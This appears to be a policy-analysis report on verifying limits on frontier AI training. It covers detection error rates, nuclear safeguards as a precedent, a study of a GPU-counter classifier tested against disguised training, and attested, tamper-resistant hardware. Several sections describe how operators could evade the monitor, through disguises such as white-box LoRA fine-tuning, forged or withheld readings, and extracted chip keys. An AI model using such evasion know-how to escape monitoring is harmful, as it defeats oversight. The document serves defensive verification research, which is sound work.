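Whether it is acceptable for 8% of alarms to point to real violators depends on what happens after an alarm. If the verifier checks each site once a year and follows up each alarm with a visit, 109 visits are a modest amount of work for finding nine violators. If it checks every day and false alarms are independent from day to day, it will have about 36,500 false alarms a year. A second, independent check with the same error rates would cut the 109 alarms to about eight violators and one innocent site, but would miss one more violator.

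The number of sites to check depends on the compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 3 to 13 false alarms per round of checks. The same source estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 sites draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, which would produce 100 to 300 false alarms at the same rate. A low threshold therefore makes violators harder to find, even if the detector works equally well on small runs.

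The verifier can trade missed runs against false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would set its detector to be sensitive, while a cloud provider would want to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Combining results from several windows can reduce both errors. If one alarm in 20 windows is enough to flag a site, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window wrongly flags 18% of innocent sites. If the verifier instead requires five alarms, it flags about one innocent site in 700,000, and a monitor that catches half of all training windows still catches more than 99% of runs. These figures again assume that the windows are independent. But a permitted job that resembles training will set off the detector repeatedly, so the verifier will have to recognise such jobs some other way.

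Finally, the monitoring must cover the relevant chips. Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will choose whichever route carries the lowest risk, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest part of the scheme. Suppose a verifier would catch 99% of secret runs in declared data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones. An evader able to use either would choose a hidden one, and the figure that matters is 20%. Improving the sensors in the declared data centres would not change it. (Baker and colleagues note an exception, which is that an evader might combine several small violations by different routes.)

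Koopmanschap and Barten write that a monitoring regime with no way to find hidden facilities covers only the computing that owners choose to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, therefore treats the search for covert projects separately from checks on declared chips.

Coverage does not have to be complete, because a large training run takes a long time on a small number of chips. Ten thousand H100s at the speed assumed earlier would take about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10^25. A verifier who could find most sites of that size might adequately enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP but miss some violations of a 10^25 limit.

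### When the cost of evasion decides

A scheme that clearly fails one of these conditions is of little use against an evader who can exploit the failure. When the failure is less clear, the outcome depends on how much the evasion costs.

Consider a disguise that makes a run k times as long. The verifier now has k times as many windows in which to notice it. If the disguise reduces the share of windows caught to r, and the misses remain independent, the evader escapes with probability

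(1 − r)^(k × n).

Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of detecting a run in each of 20 windows, and a disguise doubles the length of the run. If the disguise cuts detection to 10% per window, the evader escapes less than 2% of the time. At 5% the evader escapes about 13% of the time, and at 1% about two times in three. A disguise that lengthens the run this much therefore has to be very effective to be worth using. Shavit found a similar effect in his inspection scheme. A developer who uses fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more chances to sample each chip, and improves its odds of escape by less than 5%.

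The extra computing power a disguise needs also determines who can evade. A disguise that needs ten times the computing power would extend the 96-day run to more than two and a half years, or require 300,000 chips. Few companies could hide either, and a government might find it easier to build a secret data centre. A disguise that wastes 10% of the computing power adds about 11 days, which anybody willing to break the rule would accept. A verifier therefore needs to know how much extra computing power a disguise requires, which researchers leave out when they report only how often it succeeded.

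### How nuclear inspectors deal with time and anomalies

Nuclear safeguards are the usual precedent for AI verification, and they have never depended on perfect detection. INFCIRC/153, which sets out what states owe the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*), and also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the standard target at about 90% detection for significant diversions.

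The IAEA defines "significant" and "timely" with numbers. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb from that amount. Timely detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into finished weapon components. This would take an estimated seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors use these estimates to plan how often to check.

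A compute threshold corresponds to the significant quantity, but training has no equivalent of the conversion time. A state that has diverted used fuel still has months of work ahead, during which inspectors can discover the loss, whereas a developer who finishes a training run already has a working model. The verifier must therefore notice the run, investigate it and stop it before it ends. If an investigation takes 30 days, the verifier must detect a 96-day run by day 66. An investigation of that length cannot prevent a run that reaches the European threshold in under ten days. Shavit proposes looking for runs at a fraction of the legal limit, which gives the verifier more time but requires more inspections.

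The IAEA also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes many small amounts. An operator could likewise use all its chips for a short time or a few of them for a long time. If it used 3,000 of its 30,000 H100s, it would need about two years and eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would have more time to react but would have to detect a smaller departure from normal.

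The nuclear rules also cover diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", and the IAEA has explained that inspectors therefore need not determine what a state did with missing material. A similar rule would suit AI, because the operator would have to account for unexplained chip time without the verifier having to prove that it went into training.

Inspectors often find things that may or may not be violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier of AI rules should respond in stages. It would ask for an explanation, then investigate the site or workload, then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could require the operator to switch off its chips while it investigates. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a developer could not build up a serious violation from many doubtful ones.

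When the IAEA cannot resolve some kinds of anomaly, it re-establishes the physical inventory by measuring the nuclear material in the facility again. This is slow and expensive, but possible because the material is either still there or missing. A secret computing run leaves no comparable stock to measure. A month later, the chips are all in their racks and look as they did before, so the verifier can re-examine only whatever records it made at the time, such as power traces, network logs or copies of chip memory.

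If those records are poor, the verifier will have to use pauses more often. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off 30,000 H100s for a week would cost about $10 million. Operators might tolerate that once, after a serious alarm, but they are unlikely to tolerate it at each of the 100 innocent sites in the earlier example.

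## Can a chip's own counters reveal disguised training?

Software on the host machine can read an NVIDIA GPU's built-in counters through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) without slowing the chip down, so a verifier would not need to install any equipment. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari published what they describe as the first systematic attempt to find out whether these counters can expose a developer who disguises training. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty depends on telling training from inference.)

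Earlier researchers had found that such readings reveal a lot when nobody is hiding anything. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled readings from 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster, each training one of 26 neural network designs. The challenge was to identify the design from 60 seconds of a chip's readings. The best baseline method was right 93% of the time. When the 60 seconds came from the start of a job, no method did better than about 83%, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same whatever the model.

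Tang and colleagues designed their challenge to help operators run clusters efficiently, so it didn't test whether a classifier could catch someone trying to evade detection. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that a classifier can tell AI from other computing, but all the labelled jobs were AI training, so the results can't show that counters distinguish training from anything else.

A verifier could also collect far more detailed data. NVIDIA's profiling tool, Nsight Compute, records what each small program on the chip does, such as how many bytes it loads. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this tool to check the size of a language model that a chip was serving. The released code (sept-usc's *Wave*) tests claims about a model's size that are off by a quarter, and includes an evader who splits the model's layers into smaller pieces to get around a size limit. Checking a model's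 size is a different task from detecting training, so the method's accuracy isn't comparable with a training detector's.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, profiling in this much detail makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run. Continuous profiling would extend a 96-day training run to at least three years and five months. A verifier could use such a tool for brief spot checks, but continuous monitoring needs a method that slows the program much less.

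### From nine counters to a verdict

The nine NVML counters give only coarse measurements of a chip's activity, memory use, power draw and traffic with the rest of the server. None measures traffic over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs in the same server. Rahman and Tajdari's detector produces its verdict from these readings.

1. Software reads the nine counters once a second and cuts the readings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long.
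2. It calculates 166 features for each window. Of these, 117 are summary statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, the maximum and the spread. Another 15 measure how closely utilisation, power and memory use resemble their own values some seconds earlier. The remaining 34 include regular cycles in the power draw, growth in memory use, and the share of time the chip was idle.
3. A random forest decides whether the work is machine learning at all. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, here 400, each of which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The software combines their results into a probability.
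4. If the work is machine learning, another random forest decides whether it is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari withheld the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed from this forest, so it has to rely on how the readings vary over time.

Withholding the levels prevents the forest from memorising how much power a particular model drew on a particular chip. It also means an evader can't disguise training just by matching the power or memory level of an inference job.

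The choice of a random forest matters less than the choice of features. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, scored within a tenth of a percentage point of the random forest. Logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of the features, scored about eight points lower, so the detector's accuracy depends partly on combinations of features.

A detector that reads the counters once a second can recognize a cycle only if it lasts at least two seconds. It would detect the six-second training step implied by Meta's Llama 3 figures, but not the one-second step that Kimpson and colleagues treat as typical.

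The power counter also has gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. They found that an A100, the data-centre chip that preceded the H100, bases each power reading on only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. Software that reads the counter once a second therefore captures only 2.5% of the chip's activity. The H100's default reading averages over a whole second, which smooths out faster changes in power. A verifier would gain little by reading the counter hundreds of times a second, because NVIDIA GPUs refresh it only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025).

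Rahman and Tajdari's detector therefore can't follow the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as an electrical current probe might. It has to infer training from slower or cruder signs, such as how steady the load is and how memory use changes over time.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a simpler rule, a threshold on arithmetic intensity, would work. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. It is usually high during training and very low when a language model writes an answer for one user, so a verifier might hope to use it to tell the two apart.

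In tests on a version of the H100, 35% of the configurations that did no training (101 of 286) fell within the range that training occupies. Prefill, in which a language model reads its prompt, matched training almost exactly in one common number format, which is unsurprising because both process many tokens in parallel. Decode, in which the model generates its output one token at a time, stayed outside the training range. Image-recognition models moved into the range when they handled more images at once.

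Rahman and Tajdari chose these configurations as difficult cases, so the 35% does not estimate how much real inference resembles training. But a company could have honest reasons to run any of them, and a rule based on arithmetic intensity would flag that company as a violator.

Ansari warns that classification depends on training and inference remaining distinct, and that they may converge as developers put more computing power into inference. A detector that looks at patterns over time has more information than one that uses a single ratio, but it would need retraining as inference changes.

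### How accurate is the detector on familiar work?

The corpus contains 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering or an idle chip. The training runs included image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs. The whole corpus took 117 GPU-hours and about 65 hours of elapsed time, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

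The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. The detector classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows recorded during AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy as 30-second ones.

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous use. A chip that serves customers all day produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so the detector would wrongly flag about 88 of them. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how common training is. In the corpus, where more than half the windows came from training, about 97% of the flagged windows were genuine. In a data centre where 1% of windows came from training, about a quarter of the flagged windows would be genuine.

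Combining many windows would solve this if the false alarms are scattered, but not if they come mostly from particular permitted jobs. Rahman and Tajdari give only an overall false-alarm rate. In their last round they added more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre chips, which suggests the detector had been misclassifying some of this inference as training.

The paper presents 98.2% as a baseline without evasion, but the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all the disguised ones. The detector had been trained on other runs with the same kinds of disguise. For undisguised work alone, the reported accuracy on new runs was 100% when the training recordings covered all nine GPU models, and averaged 97.6% when the detector was tested on a workload left out of those recordings.

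The detector also transferred well to unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on eight models and at least 99.4% on the B200. These scores exceed 98.2%, probably because the test left out the disguised runs. To match these scores, a verifier would need recordings from a range of chips. A detector trained on a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, while one trained on a single data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on the others.

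This is good evidence that the counters can identify training by developers who aren't hiding it, at least on a single machine. It is a weaker test of transfer than it appears, because many of the same programs ran on several of the chips, while a regulator will face new chips and new programs at the same time.

### Five rounds of disguise and detection

Rahman and Tajdari then played both evader and verifier. In each of five rounds, they designed disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses, measured how many it caught, and retrained it on examples that included the new disguises. By the end they had 20 families of disguise.

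They tested the retrained detector in two ways. In one test, they trained it on examples that included the disguise being tested. In the other, they trained it on all but one family of disguise and tested it on the family left out. The table shows the share of disguised training that each version of the detector caught.

| Round and class of disguise | Detector trained on undisguised work only | Detector from the previous round | Retrained, disguise included | Retrained, disguise held out |
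|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | Same detector | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3. Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4. Disguises spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
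| 5. White-box disguises | Not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A detector trained only on undisguised workloads is no use against a developer trying to evade it. In the second round, it missed one disguise every time. That is reason enough not to rely on accuracy figures from tests without an evader.

The column of 100% scores shows that the detector can recognise any disguise for which the verifier has recordings. Each round of the experiment ended with retraining, so the verifier could always respond to the latest disguise. Outside the experiment, an evader who has found a disguise that works will not hand over recordings of it, which leaves the verifier unable to retrain the detector on that disguise.

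Held-out testing comes closer to that situation, but it probably still overstates the detector's performance. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one way of disguising training as inference, the detector still trained on examples of another. The previous round's detector gives a better guide to what happens when someone first uses a new class of disguise. It caught only 48–57% of training disguised as inference, compared with 87–100% after it had trained on related disguises.

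Some evidence suggests that the detector improved in general, not only against the disguises it had seen. By the fourth round, the previous round's detector caught each new single-GPU disguise at least 83% of the time and each new multi-GPU disguise at least 71% of the time. Those disguises may have been easier to catch, since several combined or extended earlier ones, and the original detector caught some of them every time.

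In the fifth round, the evader had white-box access: it knew how the fourth-round detector worked and could design its training around that knowledge. The best attack evaded the detector 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the detector, and call it a disaster scenario.

An evader may not need a spy to get access to the detector, however. The researchers released their code and invited others to attack it, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But a regulator who deployed a detector close to the published version would give every evader most of that access. A regulator could train its own version on secret recordings, though an evader could practise against the public version and hope that the disguise also fooled the regulator's.

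A verifier could also store the counter readings and, each time it retrained its detector, check the old records for runs that an earlier version had missed. Nine readings a second from 30,000 chips come to about 23 billion numbers a day, which would take up less than 100 gigabytes. The developer might already have the finished model by the time such a run was discovered, so this would help with penalties more than with prevention.

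### Which detection rate should a regulator expect?

The study gives three results that are easy to confuse.

The 98.2% figure comes from the pooled corpus, so it applies to a verifier that already has examples of the kinds of work and disguise it will encounter.

The average detection rate for held-out families is 95.2% without the white-box disguises and 92.2% with them. Each family counts equally in these averages, whether it contains one variant or eleven. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. Among those that don't require white-box access, the least detectable works by changing how busy the chip is, and it was detected 59.1% of the time. An evader who could test disguises privately would choose one like this, which would make the average irrelevant.

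The lowest detection rate was 42.6%, for a white-box disguise of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the low rate to the small number of parameters being updated and the large amount of other work surrounding the training. When the white-box evader fine-tuned the whole model instead, the detection rate was 87.4%.

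A developer can't build a frontier model from scratch with LoRA, so the result has little bearing on a 10^26 FLOP threshold for new models. It matters more for the draft treaty's cap on additional training of existing models, and for any rule against removing a model's safety training.

A detection rate of 42.6% could still catch a long training run if the detector's misses were independent, since it would miss 20 windows in a row only about once in 66,000 times. But the white-box LoRA family had only three variants, too few to tell whether a real evader's disguise would sometimes fail or work every time. Rahman and Tajdari ran only one white-box round and say more are needed to find out whether such an evader can always beat the detector.

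They also don't report how much training each of the remaining disguises sacrificed, though they write that the economics of these disguises are "unviable at frontier scale". If a disguise left a tenth of the chips' time for training and the rest went to paying customers, the operator would train more slowly but waste little computing power. Whether the disguise is viable depends on how many chips the operator has and whether the chips' other work is useful.

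The results for machines with several GPUs are more encouraging and more relevant to large models. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of disguise on machines with up to eight GPUs. When they left a family out of the detector's training data, the detector still caught at least 99.6% of it. They think this is because traffic between chips is harder to disguise than the work of a single chip, and they report that the detector picked up the NVLink traffic of large-model training.

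The explanation is plausible, but none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the detector could only have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power draw while chips waited for one another. Rahman and Tajdari list NVLink traffic among the signals a fuller monitor could add. A better reason for caution is that none of the four families was white-box, so the evader's most successful method was never tried in the setting that matters most.

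### Does energy use always give training away?

Rahman and Tajdari expect the verifier to have a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, and an evader can only spread that energy out or train less. They therefore expect energy to become more important to the detector as evaders defeat its other features.

The energy requirement does rule out some disguises. If the readings are genuine, nobody can train a large model on chips that appear idle.

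But a verifier who doesn't know how many tokens a chip processed can't read training off the total. Let I be the number of tokens a chip processes in inference, T the number it trains on, and c the energy needed to process one token in inference. The total energy is then

E = c × (I + 3T).

The verifier knows E and wants to find T. If E is 300 times c, the chip may have processed 300 tokens for customers and trained on none, processed none for customers and trained on 100, or processed 150 for customers and trained on 50. To tell these cases apart, the verifier needs to know how much inference took place. The operator could report that figure, but a dishonest operator would inflate it.

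The energy per token, c, isn't fixed either. A model with 70 billion parameters, for example, takes up 140 gigabytes. Generating one token for a single user requires reading all the parameters from memory, which takes about 42 milliseconds of chip time at an H100's 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Training on one token takes 420 billion operations, or about one millisecond at 400 trillion operations per second. Inference for a single user therefore occupies the chips for about 40 times as long per token as training does. Chips draw less power while waiting for memory, but not 40 times less, so inference uses more energy per token than training in this case.

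When a chip serves many users together, they share each fetch of the model's weights from memory, so the chip uses less energy per token. A verifier who doesn't know how many users shared the chip therefore can't tell how much energy it should have used, even with an accurate count of tokens.

The factor of three also shrinks for LoRA, where training on a token takes about twice as much computation as running the model on it. About half the work of an ordinary backward pass goes into calculating gradients for the parameters, and LoRA skips most of that because the original parameters don't change. So the energy argument is weaker for the kind of training that was hardest for Rahman and Tajdari's detector to catch.

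Their experiments give the argument little support. They added cumulative energy to the features in the third round and report that power draw helps to identify training. But over a fixed-length window, cumulative energy is just average power multiplied by time, and they withheld average power from the forest that separates training from inference. They describe that forest as relying on the shape and timing of the readings. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training. Those operators had no reason to make the two look alike, so the difference reflects ordinary practice, and an evader might be able to remove it.

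Energy readings would be much more useful to a verifier who had a trustworthy record of the inference, because the verifier could subtract the energy it should have used and see how much was left unexplained. The result would depend on the meter's accuracy. NVIDIA says its power readings are accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of up to about 5% on most of the chips they could check, or 35 watts for an H100 at full power. Each chip's error was consistent, so comparisons over time on the same chip are fairly reliable. The errors may partly cancel across thousands of chips, though Yang and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

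A meter outside the chip can also catch some side effects of a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's power counter with a smart plug at the wall. For undisguised work, the two readings agreed well once the researchers allowed for the power used by the rest of the computer. Some disguises, though, kept the computer's main processor busy, which the GPU's counters could not register. The plug then read 180–230 watts more than the GPU's counter, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work.

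It is unclear how well this clue would work in a data centre. Eight H100s at full power draw 5,600 watts, so an extra 150 watts would be less than 3% of the total. The increase would be easier to notice if the extra work grew with the number of GPUs.

### How far do the results reach?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the study had eight. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to be easier to recognise because chips in different servers must exchange so much data. They may be right, but the connections between servers differ from those inside one, so developers will have different opportunities to disguise training.

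The gap in duration is even bigger. A frontier run lasts for months, while the study's average run lasted a few minutes. Some of the features that Rahman and Tajdari added in the final round describe how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds of a job. These help if the verifier sees the job begin, but most windows in a long run fall long after the start. Large runs do restart often (Meta's was interrupted more than eight times a day on average), so the verifier would get repeated chances to observe a start. It would then have to distinguish a training restart from an inference service loading its model.

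The permitted work in the corpus also omits tasks that many AI chips commonly run. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, or common business uses such as data processing and predictive analytics. The false-alarm rate of 3.06% therefore excludes ordinary chatbot traffic, and the rate in a working data centre could be higher or lower. A regulator would need to measure it there before acting on any alarm.

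All the disguises worked at the level of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Rahman and Tajdari did not test an evader who rewrites the low-level programs that run on the chip, which could give closer control over its behaviour. Frontier developers, the evaders who matter most, employ people who write such programs to make training faster, so this limit favours the detector most when the results are applied to them.

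All nine GPU models came from NVIDIA. A monitor for AMD or Huawei GPUs, or for the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, would need comparable counters and new recordings. The general approach may work on those chips, but its detection rates would have to be measured again.

Privacy could limit the use of the counters even where they work. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving, but other experiments suggest an observer can infer a good deal from such readings. Tang and colleagues could usually identify a network's design from a minute of similar readings. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack, Energon, that used only NVML's power and temperature readings to identify the family and some settings of another user's language model.

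NVIDIA responded to Energon by recommending that operators switch off these readings where customers share a GPU or use its confidential-computing mode, which is meant to keep a customer's work secret from the operator. A regulator that wanted the readings would be asking those operators to turn them back on despite the known leak. The regulator could reduce the harm by letting only the verifier see the readings, or by having the detector run on site and release only its verdict.

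Every detection rate in the study also depends on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need protected counters, signed readings and a detector the operator can't replace, none of which was part of the experiment.

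## Can the operator forge the readings, and what would stop it?

Suppose an operator trains a model and sends the verifier recordings of ordinary inference in place of the real readings. The detector would flag the recordings about as often as it flags any permitted work, which was about 3% of windows for Rahman and Tajdari's detector. An alarm would be no more likely during training than at any other time, so the verifier could not use alarms to detect the training.

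The operator can forge the readings because it administers the host machine they pass through. Sensors and circuits on the GPU produce the readings, and the GPU's firmware collects them. A driver on the host then passes them to the NVML library, where monitoring programs read them. The operator controls the driver, the library and the monitoring programs. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity. A cloud tenant lacks that control, so forgery is mainly a problem when the operator is the suspect.

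### Following one reading from chip to verifier

Rahman and Tajdari name three protections that would make the readings trustworthy: a path from sensor to monitor that the operator can't tamper with, a signed channel from monitor to verifier, and a verified start-up of the monitoring software. To see what each one does, suppose a chip is drawing 650 watts while training a model, and the operator wants the verifier to see 400.

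1. Before monitoring begins, the chip generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the chip, and the verifier keeps a copy of the public one. The chip can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, recommend a separate key pair for each chip.
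2. When the machine starts, permanent code in the hardware checks the signature on the first piece of software before running it, and each piece then checks the next. The hardware also signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and sends it to the verifier, which is the step called attestation. This stops the operator from replacing the detector with one that labels everything as inference.
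3. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before.
4. The monitor reads 650 watts from the firmware, through a path that avoids the operator's driver. This stops the operator from changing the figure to 400 before the chip signs it.
5. The chip signs the reading together with the nonce. If the operator alters the figure on its way to the verifier, the signature no longer matches. If the operator sends an old signed reading of 400 watts, the reading carries an old nonce.
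6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and accepts the 650 watts.

The protections depend on one another, since a signed channel doesn't stop the operator from sending false readings unless the read path is also protected. A nonce proves only that the signature is new. If the operator can feed old readings into the part of the chip that signs, that part will sign them with the current nonce. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about security modules in general, whose output nobody can trust if the input was corrupt.

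An operator can also withhold readings, for example by unplugging a cable. Signatures cannot prevent this, so the verifier has to treat missing readings as a warning sign. But large clusters often lose machines and network links, which gives the operator innocent explanations for some of the gaps. The verifier would need a limit on how many missing readings it accepts, as well as a limit on false alarms.

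The private key is the most valuable target. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's key could falsify the location that the chip reports. An operator with the key could also sign invented power readings that include the correct nonce, and sign a false statement about the software, so all three protections would fail together. Giving each chip its own key limits the damage, because the operator would have to repeat the extraction on every chip it wanted to hide.

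### What current chips can attest

Some of these parts already exist. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses keys onto the H100 during manufacture, the chip checks its firmware's signature at start-up, and it can produce attestation reports. These features support NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which runs a cloud customer's work in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't see into.

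A verifier needs something similar, since it also has to rely on a machine owned by someone it doesn't trust. Attestation covers the chip's identity and software, but Monfared and colleagues point out that none of the existing tools shows how anyone uses the chip. A monitor that combined signed identity with signed readings would also go against NVIDIA's advice to switch the readings off in this mode.

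Scale is another limit, because a frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that NVIDIA's confidential computing did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, although the company had suggested that its next generation would.

Researchers have recently broken trusted execution environments with cheap physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA says its guarantees do not cover advanced physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a product that protects customers from a cloud company's software and staff. It matters much more when the suspected attacker is the operator, which owns the data center and can take as long as it likes.

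Software is the quickest way to use existing hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using trusted execution environments to produce credible records of how a developer trained a model. These records help an honest developer prove what it did on the machines it chose to include, but they can't show that it trained nothing else.

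A regulator could also ask a chip company for new firmware that collects and signs the readings. Firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software because the chip accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed. Some devices also reject older versions, because an operator might know their flaws. Petrie and Aarne caution that physical attacks can defeat the signature check on devices that lack specific defences. Because of this check, a regulator would also need the manufacturer's cooperation for every change.

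### Hardware that resists its owner

Chip security usually protects an owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the possible attacker and has physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues, in a paper from an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, observe that much of the existing work on tampering concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps tools out must also let heat escape.

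Protection against tampering comes in several strengths. A tamper-proof device would defeat every relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant one is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not all. A tamper-evident device doesn't prevent an attack, but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply afterward. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

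One design surrounds the chip with a fine electrical mesh and detects any break in it. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves, whose reflections change if anybody drills into it. Both need power, which leaves the chip exposed while it is switched off or in transit. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also describe an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing variations determine the secret key. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key, even if the power was off at the time.

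Tamper evidence may be enough to verify what chips have already done, because a large secret run needs many chips. If an operator has opened 3,000 of its 30,000 enclosures, inspectors who recognise every opened one need to examine 22 at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one. This is the same calculation as in Shavit's inspection scheme. For a smaller run that needs 300 of the chips, they would have to examine about 230. Either number is manageable, but the inspections work only if the operator can't predict which enclosures the inspectors will choose or replace the damaged ones before the inspection.

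Evidence of tampering is not enough when the verifier needs a guarantee about how a chip will be used in the future, because a government that has decided to break a treaty openly does not care whether inspectors find broken seals. Petrie and Aarne conclude that such a guarantee requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules.

That response can make honest owners lose chips to false alarms. If each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year, an operator with 30,000 chips would lose about 30 a year, which it could probably accept. At one in twenty, it would lose about 1,500. Enclosures also make ordinary repairs harder.

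### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose the most ambitious design, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. If someone interfered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the keys and could also blow fuses to make the AI chip useless.

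The guarantee processor would have far more information than the nine counters provide, because it could read the data and instructions going to and from the chip. It would not have to infer training from the pattern of power use. Guarantee processors on different chips could also exchange signed messages and add up their results. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Besides detecting training, the processors could measure how much took place, which a classifier reading the counters can't do.

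The same hardware could enforce rules. It might halt a run that passed a threshold, or stop working when a licence expired. The owner or a group of governments could set the rules.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design requirements, several of which are hard to meet together. The system must read the chip's data without slowing the links between chips much, and it must survive physical attack while fitting existing cooling and racks. They suggest that developers might accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political backing.

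They also compare ways of adding the hardware. Building it into the chip would give the best security, but a manufacturer might need one to four years to change its leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. On those figures, a company that began work in October 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Attaching separate hardware to existing chips would be faster, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such version in under two years. One option is to replace the card that connects a server to the network, because the chips' traffic already passes through it. But an attacker may find an added part easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one.

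Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack, so there are no measurements of how well it resists tampering.

### How ready is each mechanism?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. Several mechanisms appear more than once because their versions differ in maturity.

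| Rating | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative operators; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection | Refusal of service by cloud providers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
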